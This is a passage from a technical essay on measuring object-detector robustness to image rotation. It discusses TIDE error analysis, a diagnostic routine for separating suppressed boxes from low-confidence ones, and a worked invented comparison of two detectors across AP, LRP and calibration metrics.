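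The gains TIDE reports for fixing each type of error don't add up to the missing AP. For Mask R-CNN's outlines, the AP50 of 58.1 plus the gains from removing all false alarms (15.9) and all misses (17.8) comes to 91.8, not 100, because fixing both at once raises AP by more than the sum of the separate gains. The results also depend heavily on the IoU threshold. For the same network's boxes, localization errors lower AP by 6.2 points at an IoU of 0.5 and by 55.1 at 0.9. Rotation can loosen boxes without pushing their IoU below 0.5, so it makes sense to run TIDE at 0.75 as well.

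Adding a box for a missed object would require guessing its confidence. Bolya and colleagues found that this choice changed the results greatly, so they reduce the number of objects instead. TIDE also counts faulty labels as detector errors. Of Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO, 57 came from wrong or doubtful labels, as did 32 of the 100 most confident localization errors.

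The names of TIDE's error types can also mislead. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed COCO objects through the internal stages of Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. TIDE assigned about 40% of the misses to its two error types that involve badly placed boxes. Yet the stage that adjusts the boxes caused at most 2.5% of the misses, while the classifier caused between 78% and 94%. Sometimes the network had produced a good box, but non-maximum suppression deleted it in favour of a badly placed box with a higher score.

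In the same study, Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of objects in pictures taken by a humanoid robot's camera while a person turned books, bottles and cups in front of it, compared with 28.8% on COCO. The most common cause of the misses on the robot's pictures was confusion with another class, which accounted for only about a tenth of the misses on COCO. The objects turned in depth as well as in the picture plane, and there were only three classes, but the result is still a reason to look closely at TIDE's classification errors after a rotation.

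### ContextShift's diagnostic routine

The benchmark that Zlotnikov and colleagues call ContextShift comes with a five-step routine for telling missing boxes from low-confidence ones:

1. At the fixed threshold, compare misses, false alarms and total boxes per image with the clean values. More misses, fewer boxes and steady false alarms suggest missing boxes. More misses with many more false alarms suggest confusion.
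2. For each object, record the highest confidence of any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, or zero if there is none, and compare the clean and modified distributions. Then lower the threshold from 0.50 to 0.01 and see how much of the lost recall returns.
3. Compare the existence rate (the share of objects with any such box) and the confidence of the boxes that survive.
4. Repeat the third step for small, medium and large objects.
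5. Score the altered object alone, then all objects.

The results lead to a diagnosis:

| Existence rate | Confidence of surviving boxes | Recall still lost near a threshold of zero | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fall | Small change | Large | Suppression (missing boxes) |
| Small change | Large fall | Small | Lower confidence |
| Large fall | Large fall | Moderate | Both |
| Small change | Small change | Small | Effect of the threshold only |

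These distinctions don't show up in AP. In Zlotnikov and colleagues' tests, replacing the background with blurry noise lowered the existence rate by 8.4% and confidence by 6.3%, which fits the third row.

They don't define "large" and "small", however, and their own rotation results don't fit any row, because existence and confidence fall only slightly while AP50 falls a lot. A tester can avoid some of this ambiguity by computing the first two columns on rotated objects only. Computing the existence rate twice, once for boxes of any class and once for boxes of the right class, would also distinguish mislabelled objects from missed ones.

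### Human labels or the detector's own clean output

All these measures need labels, which a tester's own footage may lack. Without labels, a tester can score the detector against its own output on the unaltered images, as the NRTK demonstration does, so that every loss comes from the change to the image.

Scoring a detector against human labels and scoring it against its own output on clean images can give quite different results. Suppose that a detector finds 60 of 100 objects in clean photographs and raises 20 false alarms. On the rotated photographs, it finds 45 of those 60 objects and 5 that it had missed, and it repeats 10 of the false alarms. Against human labels, recall falls from 60% to 50%, so the detector retains 83% of its clean recall. Against its own clean output, it reproduces 55 of 80 boxes, or 69%. This second comparison counts the 10 repeated false alarms as successes and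 the 5 newly found objects as errors.

Scoring a detector against its own output on the clean photographs works for a quick check of the angle at which the output starts to change, or for monitoring a camera whose images nobody has time to label. But a poor detector can be very stable, so choosing between two detectors requires human labels. With labels, a tester can take the objects that the detector found correctly in the clean photographs and count how many it still finds after rotation, here 45 of 60, or 75%. This isolates the effect of rotation without rewarding mistakes.

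NRTK's demonstration also shows how easily this kind of test can go wrong. YOLO11n, a small detector, drops below an mAP of 0.2 at a rotation of around 30°, which the documentation suggests is a lack of robustness to rotation. But its score also falls to zero when the image is shifted by up to about 20 pixels. The documentation attributes this to the black border, but detectors normally tolerate such shifts well. The reference boxes may not have moved with the image, which would be enough to push the IoU below 0.5 for small cars and people. If so, the rotation score is also too low. Scoring a shifted copy of the images is a good way to catch such errors.

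The scoring library can return −1, meaning "not computed", when an image has no detections or no reference boxes. The demonstration changes this to 0, so a reader of the chart can't distinguish an undefined score from a complete failure.

### Two invented detectors with the same loss

In an invented example, a test set has 200 photographs with 1,000 objects of one class. Two detectors, L and M, behave identically on the upright version. Each finds 850 objects, with an IoU of 0.92 for 450 of them, 0.82 for 250 and 0.62 for 150. Tighter boxes have higher confidence, and all correct boxes score above 0.5. Each detector also produces 100 false alarms with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and the operating threshold is 0.4.

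The tester then rotates the photographs by 20°. L still finds 840 objects, but its boxes have an IoU of 0.82 for 250 of them, 0.67 for 410 and 0.57 for 180. M finds only 510, though its boxes fit as well as before. L produces 110 false alarms and M 90.

| Measure | Both, upright | L, rotated | M, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 62.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Retention of mAP | | 60% | 60% |
| AP50 | 85 | 84 | 51 |
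| AP75 | 70 | 25 | 42 |
| Objects missed at the fixed threshold | 15% | 16% | 49% |
| False alarms per photograph | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Calibration error (D-ECE, two bins) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| LRP error at the fixed threshold | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| LRP part: box fit | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| LRP part: false alarms | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| LRP part: misses | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| TIDE at IoU 0.75: localization | 15 | 59 | 9 |
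| TIDE at IoU 0.75: missed objects | 12 | 5 | 40 |
| Objects with any usable box | 85% | 84% | 51% |

(For the calibration error, the average confidence of the correct boxes is 0.80 upright, 0.79 for L and 0.78 for M, and that of the false alarms is 0.45.)

Both detectors lose 25 points of mAP, but AP50 is enough to tell them apart, and the number of misses at a fixed threshold confirms the difference. AP75 falls for both, but much further for L. Their total LRP errors are almost equal, and only the components of LRP differ. Calibration error hardly changes for either detector, even though M now misses 340 objects it used to find.

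At its default IoU threshold of 0.5, TIDE would report no localization errors for L, because all its boxes still pass. At 0.75, the localization figure is the largest in the table. The figure for missed objects falls from 12 to 5, although L misses ten more objects than before. This is because fixing misses adds little AP when most of the other boxes are too loose to count, so TIDE's figures are best for ranking the errors within one run.

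ContextShift's routine correctly diagnoses M, which has many fewer usable boxes, nearly unchanged confidence and no recall to regain at a lower threshold. It wrongly puts L in the bottom row, "effect of the threshold only", because no step measures how well a box fits once its IoU passes 0.5.

For a search team, or for counting animals, L is much better because it finds 840 objects and M finds 510. A robot arm that needs an IoU of at least 0.75 to grip an object could use 420 of M's boxes but only 250 of L's. The arm would also fail less often with M, since 18% of M's correct detections are too loose for it, compared with 70% of L's. The objects M misses may matter little if they come past again on a conveyor belt at a different angle.

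Neither detector suits a vehicle that must find every pedestrian and judge each one's distance from the box. L is probably easier to fix, since the cause may be loose boxes in its training data, and a second network could also tighten the boxes it predicts. M would need training on rotated photographs.
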